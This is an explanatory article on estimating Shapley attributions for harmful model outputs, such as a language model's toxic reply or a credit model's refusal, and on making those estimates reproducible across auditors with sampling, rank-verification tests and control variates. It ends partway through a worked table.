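# Control variates for reproducible Shapley attributions of harmful model outputs in audits

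## What is a Shapley attribution of a harmful output, and why is it estimated by sampling?

A Shapley attribution divides the numerical score of a single model output among the parts of the input behind that output. It is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a group's winnings among its members. Machine-learning researchers have used it since around 2010 to explain individual predictions, and an auditor can apply it to a harmful output, such as a chatbot's toxic reply or a credit model's refusal of someone who would have repaid. Computing the exact division takes a number of model runs that doubles with every extra input part, so software usually estimates it from a random sample. Because random samples differ, two auditors who follow the same procedure can get different figures. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser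 and Hooker, 2023) proposed reducing this variation with a control variate, a statistical technique that corrects one estimate by the known error of another.

### Two outputs to explain

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses everyone above a cutoff, including an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the bank to state the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must match the factors it actually considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that this duty remains in force after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and after a 2026 change to Regulation B.

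Regulation B does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, suggested using Shapley values in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Their method gives each factor a share of the gap between the refused applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

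The other case is a language model that answers a prompt with something toxic. The auditor wants to know which part of the prompt the toxicity depends on. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) kept only inputs whose outputs scored at least 0.8 for toxicity, then measured the contribution of each token (a word or piece of a word) with integrated gradients, a technique that requires access to the model's internal derivatives. Computing Shapley values requires only running the model on altered inputs and observing the outputs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies Shapley values to language models by treating tokens, sentences or concepts in the prompt as the members of the group.

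### From an output to a value function

The target model is the model under audit. A *feature* is a part of its input that receives a share of the score, such as a table column, a word or a segment of a prompt. The auditor decides how to divide the input into features, and a careless division can produce impossible inputs. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) treat an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilization as a single feature, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of the three would make the record contradict itself.

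A *coalition* is a subset of the features that the auditor keeps while removing or replacing the others. The *harm score* measures how harmful an output is. For the toxic reply, it can be the probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns. For the refused applicant, it can be the model's estimated log odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the default probability, since a higher value means a stronger case for refusal. The *value function* v(S) is the harm score of the target model's output when the auditor keeps only the features in coalition S.

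Few models can run on an input with missing features, so a *baseline* has to stand in for the features that are removed. Sudjianto and Burakov use the values of an applicant who passed. Naudot and colleagues start from the empty prompt, which is still a valid input to a language model, so v of the empty coalition is a real score and need not be zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average the model's output over values that the missing features could take, in practice usually values from a dataset. Attributions with different baselines measure slightly different things, so they can disagree even when both are exact.

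The *marginal contribution* of a feature is the change in v when that feature joins a coalition. A feature has one marginal contribution for each coalition it could join, and these can differ greatly. For example, a request to write in an angry voice might not change v on its own but might change it a lot once the prompt also names a target.

### Averaging over orders

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley reduced each player's many marginal contributions to a single value by averaging them in a particular way. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated the definition as a random experiment. The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and a player's value is the expected rise in the total when that player joins.

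In one of Shapley's own examples, a matched pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one player holds a right glove and two others hold a left glove each. The right-glove holder completes a pair unless they arrive first, which occurs in a third of the orders, so their value is two thirds of a dollar. They get the larger share because right gloves are scarcer, but the two left-glove holders still get a sixth of a dollar each.

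With features in place of players, the *Shapley value* of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out and s is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The values always add up to v(all) − v(none). When features are added one at a time, in any order, the successive changes in v sum to this difference, so their average over all orders does too. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list it with three other conditions: features that act identically get equal shares, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and each feature's value in the sum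 of two games is the sum of its values in the two games. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total meets all four.

### A prompt with three segments

Suppose a prompt has three segments. Segment A tells the model to write as an angry commenter. Segment B sets a topic and names an ethnic group. Segment C says to stay polite. The auditor deletes segments to form coalitions, and a toxicity classifier scores the replies. The scores here are made up, to keep the arithmetic short:

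- v(B) = 0.2 and v(BC) = 0.2
- v(AB) = 0.8
- v(ABC) = 0.6
- v = 0 for every other coalition, including the empty one

The topic alone produces a mildly toxic reply, the angry persona makes it vicious, and the plea for politeness reduces the toxicity somewhat. Without B, the reply is not toxic. The table shows the calculation of A's Shapley value.

| Segments already present | Score before A | Score after A | Marginal contribution | Weight | Product |
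|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.100 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.133 |

The products sum to 0.233, which is A's Shapley value. B's marginal contributions are 0.2 with nothing present, 0.8 after A, 0.2 after C and 0.6 after A and C, and the same weights give B a value of 0.433. C changes the score only when A and B are both present, lowering it by 0.2. That case has a weight of one third, so C's value is −0.067. The three values sum to 0.6, which equals v(ABC) − v(none).

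Deleting C, the plea for politeness, from the full prompt would raise toxicity by 0.2, yet C gets credit for a reduction of only 0.067. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's equivalent formula for the Shapley value explains why. It splits the score into effects that belong to particular groups of features, then divides each effect equally within its group. Here B has an effect of 0.2 on its own. A and B together add another 0.6 that neither produces alone, and the three together add −0.2. A therefore gets half of 0.6 and a third of −0.2, which is 0.233 again. B gets the same plus its own 0.2. C gets only its third of −0.2, since there would be no toxicity to restrain without the other two.

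Deleting each segment from the full prompt in turn and reporting the drop in score takes less computation than a Shapley attribution, but the drops may not sum to the score. Here they are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, which sum to 0.8, while the score is only 0.6. In other cases the drops sum to too little. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1", where the answer is still 1 when either input is hidden, so one-at-a-time deletion assigns zero to both. The Shapley calculation, with unknown values taken as equally likely to be 0 or 1, gives each input 1/8, and the two shares account for the full rise from an expected answer of 3/4 to a certain 1.

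Dividing joint effects equally is still a convention, and it is open to objection. Shanklin and colleagues construct a refused applicant whose short credit history and high utilization raise the log odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5 independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no prompt to check it. Deleting features one at a time does worse in another of their cases, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any blame. An auditor can safely read a Shapley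 value as a share of the score under a stated rule of division, but not as a prediction of what will happen if someone edits that one feature.

### The cost of an exact answer

The three-segment prompt has eight coalitions, and the calculation above used all eight scores. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, because each feature is either in or out.

| Features | Coalitions to score |
|---|---|
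| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 1.13 quadrillion |

At one reply per second, computing exact Shapley values takes 17 minutes for ten prompt segments and 12 days for twenty. For fifty features, even a fast credit model running a thousand times per second would need more than 35,000 years.

So an auditor with few features should score every coalition. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with their credit records, which they group into six features. Each comparison with a passing applicant takes 64 model runs, and they average over 50 applicants who passed only narrowly. For one refused applicant in their simulated data, the gap in log odds is 1.76, so the estimated odds of default are nearly six times those of the applicants who narrowly passed. Delinquency adds 1.87 to the gap and file age adds 0.40, while the other four features each reduce it by between 0.07 and 0.18.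 These figures are exact for those 50 comparisons because every coalition was scored, but the 50 applicants were drawn at random from more than 2,000 who narrowly passed, and a different draw would shift the figures.

Some models also have a structure that allows Shapley values to be computed exactly and quickly. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees too. There is no such shortcut for large language models or for neural networks trained on wide tables of customer data, and grouping fifty columns into six may blur the distinction the auditor is looking for. Auditors therefore estimate Shapley values for these models by sampling.

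### Permutation sampling

Shapley's definition is already a random experiment, and the most direct estimator simply performs it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought this approach to the explanation of individual predictions, building on an earlier order-sampling algorithm for games in general by Javier Castro and colleagues. Some papers call it Shapley sampling. For one feature i it goes like this:

1. Draw a random order of all the features.
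2. Draw a random record from the data to serve as the baseline. With a fixed baseline this step drops out.
3. Keep the audited input's values for the features that come before i in the order, take the rest from the baseline, and score the result.
4. Switch i to its value in the audited input as well, and score again.
5. Record the difference, which is one marginal contribution.
6. Repeat m times and average.

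An auditor with a fixed baseline can save work by adding every feature in order, one at a time, because each step gives the marginal contribution of a different feature. In the three-segment prompt, the order B, A, C gives marginal contributions of 0.2 for B, 0.6 for A and −0.2 for C.

Those numbers are far from the true Shapley values of 0.433, 0.233 and −0.067. An estimator is *unbiased* if its estimates average out to the true value over many runs with fresh random draws. *Sampling variance* measures how widely those estimates scatter around their own average. Permutation sampling is unbiased for whichever value function the auditor chose. Over the six possible orders, A's marginal contributions are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and their mean is A's Shapley value, 0.233, though no single order gives that value. An auditor normally performs only one run, and a single run of an unbiased estimator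 can still be far from the true value.

The variance of the estimate is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single marginal contribution and m is the number of sampled orders. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orders. For segment A, σ² is about 0.059, which gives a standard deviation of 0.024 with 100 orders and 0.012 with 400.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this to choose m. Drawing m = (2.58)² σ²/e² samples puts 99% of the estimates within a distance e of the true value. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires at most about 65,000 samples per feature, regardless of the number of features. Each sample takes two model runs. With twenty features, the total is up to 2.6 million runs, more than the roughly one million coalitions that an exact calculation with a fixed baseline would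 need. With fifty features, sampling needs up to 6.5 million runs, while the exact calculation would need about a quadrillion.

The worst case is rare, though. Across the 23 data sets tested, the largest variance for any feature was 0.44, and on those with exact values to compare against, about a thousand samples per feature already gave a reasonably small error. For segment A, the same formula gives about 3,900 orders. A credit model on a laptop can easily evaluate that many, but the computation is substantial when every score requires a new reply from a large language model.

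### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko set it out, starts afresh for each feature. Lundberg and Lee found a way to estimate all the values together, by regression. They started from LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, and worked out which weights would make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. (Econometricians had an equivalent formula already, as they discovered while writing the paper.) The estimator, KernelSHAP, works as follows:

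1. Score the full input and the baseline, which gives v(all) and v(none).
2. Draw coalitions at random, where a coalition of size s has a probability proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]. C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
3. Score each drawn coalition.
4. Find one number per feature such that, for each drawn coalition, the numbers of its members add up as nearly as possible to v(S) − v(none). "As nearly as possible" means the smallest sum of squared errors.
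5. While fitting, force the numbers for all features to add up to exactly v(all) − v(none).

The probabilities in step 2 are highest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a particular coalition of size one is 70 times as likely to be drawn as a particular coalition of size five. Small coalitions show most clearly what a feature does almost on its own, and large ones show most clearly what is lost when a feature is removed from an almost complete input.

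A straight-line fit can return Shapley values even when the model is not linear, as the three-segment prompt shows. With three features, the formula gives all six coalitions between empty and full the same weight. Let a, b and c be the unknown shares, which must sum to 0.6. Fitting the single segments exactly would require a = 0, b = 0.2 and c = 0. Fitting the pairs exactly would require a + b = 0.8, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.2, which, given the fixed total, means c = −0.2, b = 0.6 and a = 0.4. Each share therefore has two targets, and the midpoints for a, b and c are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. These sum to 0.5, so the constraint spreads the missing 0.1 equally across the shares, giving 0.233, 0.433 and −0.067, the same Shapley values as before.

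In practice the auditor fits the regression only to the sampled coalitions. Every score is used to estimate every feature's share, and Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, point out that if v is a sum of separate feature effects, KernelSHAP returns the exact values once the sample contains enough different coalitions. For other v, its accuracy seems to depend on how close v is to such a sum.

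The regression estimate is slightly biased. It divides by quantities that depend on which coalitions were sampled, so its average over many runs may not equal the Shapley values exactly. Goldwasser and Hooker, relying on earlier work by Ian Covert and Su-In Lee, treat this bias as negligible. The variation between samples is harder to dismiss. Suppose a tiny sample from the three-segment prompt contains only B, AB and BC. The same fitting procedure then returns 0.467 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.133 for C. The shares still sum to 0.6, as the constraint guarantees, but the angry persona now ranks above the topic as the main source of the toxicity, and the auditor cannot tell from the output that a different sample would have reversed the order.

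## What does it mean for a second auditor to reproduce an attribution?

Suppose the auditor whose sample happened to contain only B, AB and BC reports that segment A, the angry persona, contributes most to the toxic reply. A second auditor tries to check this result using the same target model, prompt, baseline and toxicity classifier.

In an *exact repetition*, the second auditor runs the same procedure with the same random draws and should get exactly the same numbers. In an *independent rerun*, the second auditor repeats the procedure with fresh random draws, so the numbers will differ a little even if nobody has made a mistake. The auditors then have to decide what counts as a match. They can require the numbers to agree within each run's reported error, or they can require only the same conclusion, usually the same top features.

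The attribution that puts A on top would pass an exact repetition every time, although it is wrong.

### Why not just publish the seed?

Software draws random coalitions using a generator whose whole sequence depends on one starting number, the seed. If the first auditor publishes the seed along with the code, anyone can regenerate the same coalitions and the same Shapley values. This exact repetition helps detect altered figures, misreported settings and faulty installations, but it does not fully solve the problem of reproducibility.

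Reusing the seed reproduces the first run's error along with its result. With the seed that produced the sample B, AB and BC, A gets a value of 0.467 on every repetition, while its true value is 0.233, so an auditor learns no more about the true value from a thousand repetitions than from one.

Publishing a seed also doesn't show how the auditor chose it. With permutation sampling at 12 orders per feature on the three-segment prompt, A ranks above B for just under 2% of seeds. An auditor who would rather blame the persona than the topic could try a hundred seeds without disclosing it, and would have a better than four in five chance of finding one that puts A first. A second auditor using that seed would then reproduce the report exactly. Auditors could prevent this by announcing the procedure first and taking the seed from a later public lottery draw, but the resulting estimates would still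 have sampling error.

Nor does the seed always deliver the exact repetition it promises. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the seed setting of the Kernel SHAP software does not control all of its internal randomness when it samples only some of the coalitions. (If the target model itself answers the same prompt differently each time, the explainer's seed has no hold on that either.)

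Fixing the seed makes runs agree without making them more accurate, and using cluster centers as the baseline can do the same. Hwang and colleagues compared a baseline of 100 randomly drawn background records with one of 100 cluster centers that summarize the training data. The centers made repeated runs nearly identical. But on a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three lists they produced for a decision tree differed from the list computed with the full training data by more than a benchmark amount, compared with 6% for randomly drawn records. The centers define a different value function, so the runs agreed on attributions for that function rather than for the one defined by the full training data.

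For an audit, then, the independent rerun is the standard that matters.

### When do two sets of numbers agree?

Let φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ be two auditors' estimates for the same feature, and let SE₁ and SE₂ be their standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show over many independent reruns. The two estimates agree if

|φ̂₁ − φ̂₂| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The square root appears because the variances of two independent estimates add when one is subtracted from the other. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so two careful auditors will still fail the test for a given feature about one time in twenty.

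The standard error comes from the variance of a single sampled marginal contribution, which is easy to work out for the three-segment prompt because its segments can be ordered in only six ways.

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For A that is (0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4²)/6 − 0.2333² = 0.1133 − 0.0544 = 0.0589. For B it is 0.2467 − 0.1878, also 0.0589. The two variances are equal because B's six contributions are A's six in a different order, each raised by the 0.2 that B produces alone, and adding a constant does not change a variance.

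If both auditors use 100 orders, each standard error is 0.024 and the test allows a difference of 0.067. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.21 therefore agree, but estimates of 0.30 and 0.21 do not. In a real audit nobody knows the variance of 0.0589, so each auditor estimates it from the spread of the sampled contributions. KernelSHAP doesn't produce separate contributions, so Goldwasser and Hooker describe a bootstrap for it in their control-variate paper. The auditor redraws the sampled coalitions with replacement many times, refits the regression each time, and measures how much the fitted values vary.

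Checking whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlap is a looser test, which would allow a difference of up to 0.095 here.

A more serious weakness of the agreement test is that imprecise runs pass it easily. With 12 orders each, the allowance grows to 0.19, nearly as large as A's Shapley value. So auditors should also agree beforehand on the largest standard error they will accept. Chance failures also become more likely as the number of features grows. With twenty features and independent errors, the probability of at least one such failure is 64%, and raising the factor from 1.96 to about 3.02 lowers it to 5%.

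A failed test can also mean that the stated errors omit a source of variation. In Hwang and colleagues' Give Me Some Credit experiments, there were ten features and the budget covered all 1,024 coalitions. An auditor who counted only the error from sampling coalitions would have stated an error of zero. The runs still differed because each drew its own 100 background records. Two auditors in that position should either share the background records, so that they estimate the same value function, or include the variation from redrawing them in their standard errors.

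### Close numbers, different conclusions

Those same experiments show that close Shapley values are not enough, because two runs can still disagree on the leading feature. The experiments applied Kernel SHAP five times to each of 9,000 loan records, with an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, as the target model. Practically no pair of runs had Shapley values farther apart, in straight-line distance, than a benchmark built from randomly generated attributions. Yet the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. A method that picks more representative background records reduced this only to 32.0%.

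According to the paper, small shifts reordered the features because several had similar values, but it did not measure the gaps between values within individual attributions. On two smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97% of runs.

For a refused borrower, the ranking of features can be the main use of an attribution. Hwang and colleagues open with an applicant from German Credit, a widely used set of about a thousand loan records. The applicant's top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. A lender that took its stated reasons from a single run could send the borrower either list.

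Two runs can also disagree about the size of every Shapley value and still name the same top features, if those features are far enough ahead of the rest. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) treat finding the top features as a separate problem from estimating all the values, and report that a method that does well at one need not do well at the other. An auditor therefore needs to test a claim about the top features separately from a claim about the values.

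### Testing a ranking after the fact

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a method for determining how much of an observed ranking the auditor can trust, using only the Shapley estimates and standard errors from a single run. They rank features by absolute value, so a segment that strongly reduces toxicity also counts as important.

The statistics come from Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*. Suppose feature 1 has the highest estimate, x₁, and feature j is a rival with estimate xⱼ. An ordinary test would compute

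z = (x₁ − xⱼ) / √(SE₁² + SEⱼ²)

and take 1 − Φ(z) as the p-value, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. But the auditor picked feature 1 for the test because it came first, and whichever feature comes first has probably had some luck. The corrected p-value is

p = [1 − Φ(z)] / [1 − Φ(t)],

where t depends on how far feature 1 had to rise to win at all. Against the runner-up, t is zero, so the denominator is one half and the p-value doubles. A 5% test therefore requires z to exceed 1.96, where an ordinary one-sided test would require 1.645.

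If all the standard errors are equal, it is enough to test the winner against the runner-up. If they differ, this shortcut can confirm a false winner. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a case with five features in which the true leader has a very noisy estimate that happens to fall below third place. Testing the winner against the runner-up gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and at a nominal 5% level this shortcut picks a false winner at least 34.4% of the time. The full test compares the winner with every feature below it and keeps the largest p-value, which in this case is 0.42. It needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because the winner has to pass all of them.

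An auditor can use the test in two ways. To verify a ranking, the auditor tests the top feature against every feature ranked below it, then does the same for the second feature, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The features that passed are in the right order with at least 95% confidence. To verify a set, such as the top five features in any order, the auditor fixes the size of the set beforehand and tests each feature in it against every feature outside it. The set test is usually easier to pass, and it is all a lender needs for a refusal notice that lists reasons without ranking them.

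The test assumes independent estimates. Permutation sampling with separate draws for each feature satisfies this assumption, but KernelSHAP does not, because it estimates every feature from the same coalitions. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) removes the assumption for normally distributed estimates.

### How often a single run supports its own ranking

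Goldwasser and Hooker trained small neural networks on five datasets: census incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, two breast cancer datasets and German Credit. They drew 30 inputs from each dataset and computed each input's Shapley values 50 times, using both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP with a popular software package's default budget of slightly over 2,048 coalitions.

On more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, the test could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. The median input had one verified rank. At the 20% level, the median rose to two and the maximum was six. The earlier method in *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2024) tended to verify fewer ranks at every level.

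Requiring a run to verify the leading feature is a stricter standard than requiring two runs to agree. Suppose only two features compete, and the true leader comes first in 96% of reruns. Its lead then averages 1.75 standard errors, so a single run will contain enough evidence to verify it only about 42% of the time.

When the test did verify something, it was rarely wrong. With the limit on errors set at 5%, the highest error rate for any input was 4%. The authors had no exact Shapley values, so they treated the most common ranking among the 50 runs as the truth. They argue that this ranking is very unlikely to be wrong, because a wrong one would almost never appear in 80% of the runs. The argument is weaker when the Shapley values are close together. A run that verifies nothing counts as error-free, so a low error rate does not show that any one ranking appeared that often.

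### Sampling until the ranking holds

Adding samples after a failed test and retesting on the same growing sample inflates the error, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that handle this differently.

StableSHAP uses permutation sampling, starting with 100 samples per feature, and then runs the ranking test. If two features are too close to separate, it discards their samples, calculates how many they need, and draws that many new ones, up to 10,000 per feature. The other features keep their existing samples. On one census record, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that its first 100 samples were enough. With the same total number of samples, ordinary permutation sampling misranked features more often.

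SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and keeps all its data. It is named after the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every 1,000 samples, the algorithm divides the likelihood of the data if the higher-ranked feature truly leads by their likelihood if it does not. It accepts the ranking once this ratio is large enough for every pair that matters. With a 10% error limit, the ratio has to reach 8. Wald's rule stays valid however often the ratio is checked, but it requires stronger evidence in return. Sampling was stopped at 50,000 samples.

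They tried each algorithm in 40 settings, one for each combination of dataset (five in all), number of top features (two or five), whether those features were ordered or treated as a set, and error limit (10% or 20%).

| Procedure | Settings that converged | Worst error, 10% limit | Worst error, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after the fact | does not apply | 8% | 12% |
| StableSHAP | 40 of 40 | 10% | 20% |
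| SPRT-SHAP | 29 of 40 | 0% | 8% |

SPRT-SHAP failed 11 times, always when trying to put features in order. Two failures were on the top two features of one of the breast cancer datasets. The other nine were on the top five features, which it ordered successfully in only one of ten settings, though it verified the top five as an unordered set on every dataset.

The error rates for both algorithms leave out hard inputs, because they cover only inputs on which the algorithm reached a verdict in at least 90% of its runs. They are therefore weak evidence about inputs where features have nearly equal attributions. On such inputs, repeated attempts with StableSHAP also raise the chance of a false verdict, even with fresh samples. If two features are exactly tied, each new attempt at the 5% level carries another 5% chance of a false verdict, so the chance over two attempts is nearly 10%. The cap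 on samples limits this risk, but an auditor who uses StableSHAP should report how many attempts it took.

### How many samples does a ranking need?

StableSHAP decides how many samples to redraw by setting z equal to 1.96 and solving for the sample size. If both features get the same number of samples n, then

n = (1.96 / gap)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where the gap is the difference between the two Shapley values and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single marginal contribution. For B against A the gap is 0.2 and both variances are 0.0589. That gives 96.04 × 0.1178 = 11.3, so about 12 orders per feature.

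The figure of 12 is optimistic because the expected result only just passes at that point, so about half of all runs would still fall short. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of perhaps 10%, which raises the figure to 13. An auditor who wants to pass nine times in ten needs 31. The normal approximation is also rough with so few samples. Goldwasser and Hooker worry about it only when the number of samples is as low as around 30, and 12 is well below that. A's contribution takes just three values and is zero half the time, so a variance estimate from 12 draws can easily be wrong.

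The formula also assumes separate draws for each feature. If two features share their draws, the relevant variance is that of the difference between their contributions, which Kolpaczki and colleagues write as σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance. Sharing therefore reduces the variance when the covariance is positive and increases it when the covariance is negative. Suppose the auditor takes every segment's contribution from the same orders. The contributions in an order always sum to 0.6, so when B gets more, A tends to get less. The covariance is −0.054, the variance of the difference nearly doubles to 0.227, and the auditor needs 22 orders instead of 12.

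Kolpaczki and colleagues propose drawing one coalition at a time and measuring how much each feature adds to the coalition or, if the feature is already a member, how much removing it takes away. They conjecture that this usually makes the covariance positive. For A and B, the covariance is 0.016, and 9 rounds are enough.

No sampling scheme removes the gap from the formula, however, and the gap enters as a square. Keeping the variances at 0.0589 and shrinking only the distance between the two features gives:

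| Gap between the two features | Orders needed per feature |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 1,132 |
| 0.002 | 113,114 |

If each sample needs two model runs and the model gives one reply per second, resolving a gap of 0.02 takes 75 minutes, and a gap of 0.002 takes more than five days. No sample size can resolve an exact tie.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, reach the same limit by a different method. They run an explainer many times and measure how little two features' scores overlap, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, their formula gives A and B a separation of 0.92 at 12 orders each. If the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.02, the separation falls to 0.20. In simulated data where all true importances lay between 0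 and 0.4, adding features brought those importances closer together, and fewer of the top ranks stayed reliable.

An auditor facing a near-tie can report that the run did not separate the two features, and a second auditor can check that statement with an independent rerun. The first auditor can instead use a control variate to reduce the variance. Removing 90% of the variance would cut the number of orders needed to separate a gap of 0.02 from 1,132 to 114, but a gap of 0.002 would still require more than 11,000.

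## How does a control variate reduce variance without shifting the answer?

Suppose an auditor estimates A's Shapley value in the three-segment prompt from ten random orders, and B happens to come before A in seven of them, though it does so in only half of all possible orders. The angry persona (A) raises toxicity only when the topic (B) is already present, so this sample overstates A's influence. If two of the seven orders are B, A, C, A's average contribution is 0.32, above the true value of 0.233.

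In a real audit the true value is unknown, so the auditor can't measure this error directly. But the auditor can run the same ten orders through a simpler function with known Shapley values, called the *proxy*, and measure the error there. Let the proxy g(S) be 0.2 if S contains B, plus another 0.5 if S contains both A and B. This is a crude copy of the target, since it ignores C and puts the joint effect of A and B at 0.5 instead of 0.6. But its Shapley values can be calculated without sampling, by dividing each effect equally within its group. A gets half of 0.5, or 0.25. B gets 0.2 plus the other half, or 0.45. C gets zero.

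On the ten orders, A's average contribution to the proxy is 0.35, which is 0.10 too high. The sample has probably overstated A's contribution to the target by a similar amount. Subtracting 0.10 from the estimate of 0.32 gives 0.22, which is much closer to the true value.

A control variate is this correction with an adjustable multiplier:

adjusted = T − c(P − P*)

T is the estimate for the target, P is the estimate for the proxy from the same sample, P* is the proxy's known Shapley value, and c is a number the auditor chooses, which was 1 in the example. Goldwasser and Hooker apply the formula to one feature at a time, with a Taylor approximation of the target model as the proxy.

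### Why the expected answer stays where it is

For any fixed c, averaging over many independent reruns gives

E[adjusted] = E[T] − c(E[P] − P*).

Permutation sampling is unbiased for both the proxy and the target, so E[P] equals P* and the correction term c(E[P] − P*) is zero. The adjusted estimate therefore has expected value E[T], the target's true Shapley value. KernelSHAP is slightly biased, so its adjusted estimate has the target's bias minus c times the proxy's bias.

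The proof does not require g to resemble v, so two auditors can use different proxies and different values of c and still estimate the same quantity.

A deliberately bad proxy illustrates this. If we add 0.3 to g whenever A is present, A's Shapley value in the proxy becomes 0.55, more than double its true value in the target. In the ten-order sample, the proxy's estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.65, but its known value also rises by 0.3, so the difference between them is still 0.10 and the adjusted estimate is still 0.22.

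Adding the same constant to every coalition's score doesn't change the marginal contributions, because the constant cancels out of each difference. Some other estimators weight each coalition's score separately, so the overall level of the scores affects their variance. *Adalina* (2026) subtracts a constant from every score and tunes it during sampling to reduce the error. The estimate stays unbiased because a constant function has Shapley values of zero.

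Getting the scale wrong does more harm. If the auditor multiplies g by ten and keeps c = 1, the adjusted contributions over the six orders still average 0.233, so the estimate remains unbiased, but the variance of a single contribution rises from 0.0589 to 5.14, which makes the estimate useless. Dividing c by ten brings the variance back to 0.0589.

P* does have to be right. If the auditor enters 0.30 instead of 0.25, with c = 1, every adjusted estimate is 0.05 too high, however many orders the auditor uses. A second auditor who copies the wrong P* will reproduce the error, so P* is worth recalculating from the proxy's definition.

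### How much variance remains

The variance of the adjusted estimate is

Var(T) − 2c Cov(T, P) + c² Var(P).

This is a quadratic in c. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best multiplier,

c = Cov(T, P) / Var(P),

and putting that back into the formula leaves

Var(T) − Cov(T, P)² / Var(P) = (1 − ρ²) Var(T),

where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. The sign of ρ doesn't matter, because a negative correlation simply makes c negative. Nor does c have to be exact: any value between zero and twice the best one still lowers the variance.

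For A in the three-segment prompt, the whole calculation fits in a table. The last column uses the best c, which is 0.933.

| Order | Contribution to target | Contribution to proxy | Adjusted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.367 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

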